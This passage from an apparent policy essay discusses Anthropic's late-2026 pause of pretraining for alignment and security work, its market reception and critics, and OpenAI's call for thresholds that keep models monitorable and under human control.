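On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced the first substantial slowdown that he did not attribute to a security incident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long and expensive stage that gives a model its basic abilities, until at least January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of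 the model. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring teams, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If these teams do what Amodei intends, each transfer both adds to safety work and takes away from capabilities work. A hundred people would also be a large addition to a field with about 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, and no fellowship programme can supply that many who already know how a leading company builds its models.

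Anthropic now waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so the company can end them as freely as it dropped its pledge in February. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time.

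Gan models a company that devotes all its computing power to safety, and assumes that this halves the danger every 2.9 months. At that rate, six weeks would reduce the danger by 28%, and OpenAI's eleven days by 8%. Anthropic's gain would be smaller because it devotes far less than all its computing power to safety.

The delay came at a financially convenient time. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising \$81.3 billion according to UA.News. (The figure of \$93.5 billion given earlier probably includes the extra 15% of shares that banks can usually sell after an offering.) On the day of Amodei's announcement the shares rose 16%, adding roughly \$265 billion to the company's value. Investors evidently didn't panic, though the rise doesn't prove that they liked the delay, because a broker recommended the shares and an important index added them on the same day. UA.News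 cites a forecast from Yahoo Finance that any loss of revenue might not appear until the second half of 2027, and only if the delay continued beyond January.

Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that slowing down could give investors a clearer path to profit, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have accused Anthropic of frightening the public to obtain rules that would protect it from smaller rivals. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this, because companies that capture their regulators usually do it slowly and in private, and the debate over AI has been loud and public. If Albergotti is right, a company's financial interest and its employees' fears could both favor slowing down for a while. That would make it easier to start, but we would still know little about what Anthropic would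 do if a delay began to drive customers away.

A few hours after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold of ability, starting with whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This goes further than OpenAI's 2018 charter, which promised only to help another developer finish building AGI.

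Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. To help, OpenAI promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such figures could show companies when one of them races ahead. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison difficult. Altman and Brockman did not say what should happen to a company that broke the rules, and they announced no delay to match Anthropic's.

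The November delay fits Epiphany's view best of these episodes, because people who feared the technology were in charge of a leading company and used their position to hold it back. Reaching that position took them almost six years and tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic plans to start training in January if it is satisfied with its progress on security, and its rivals have had the weeks of the delay to catch up.
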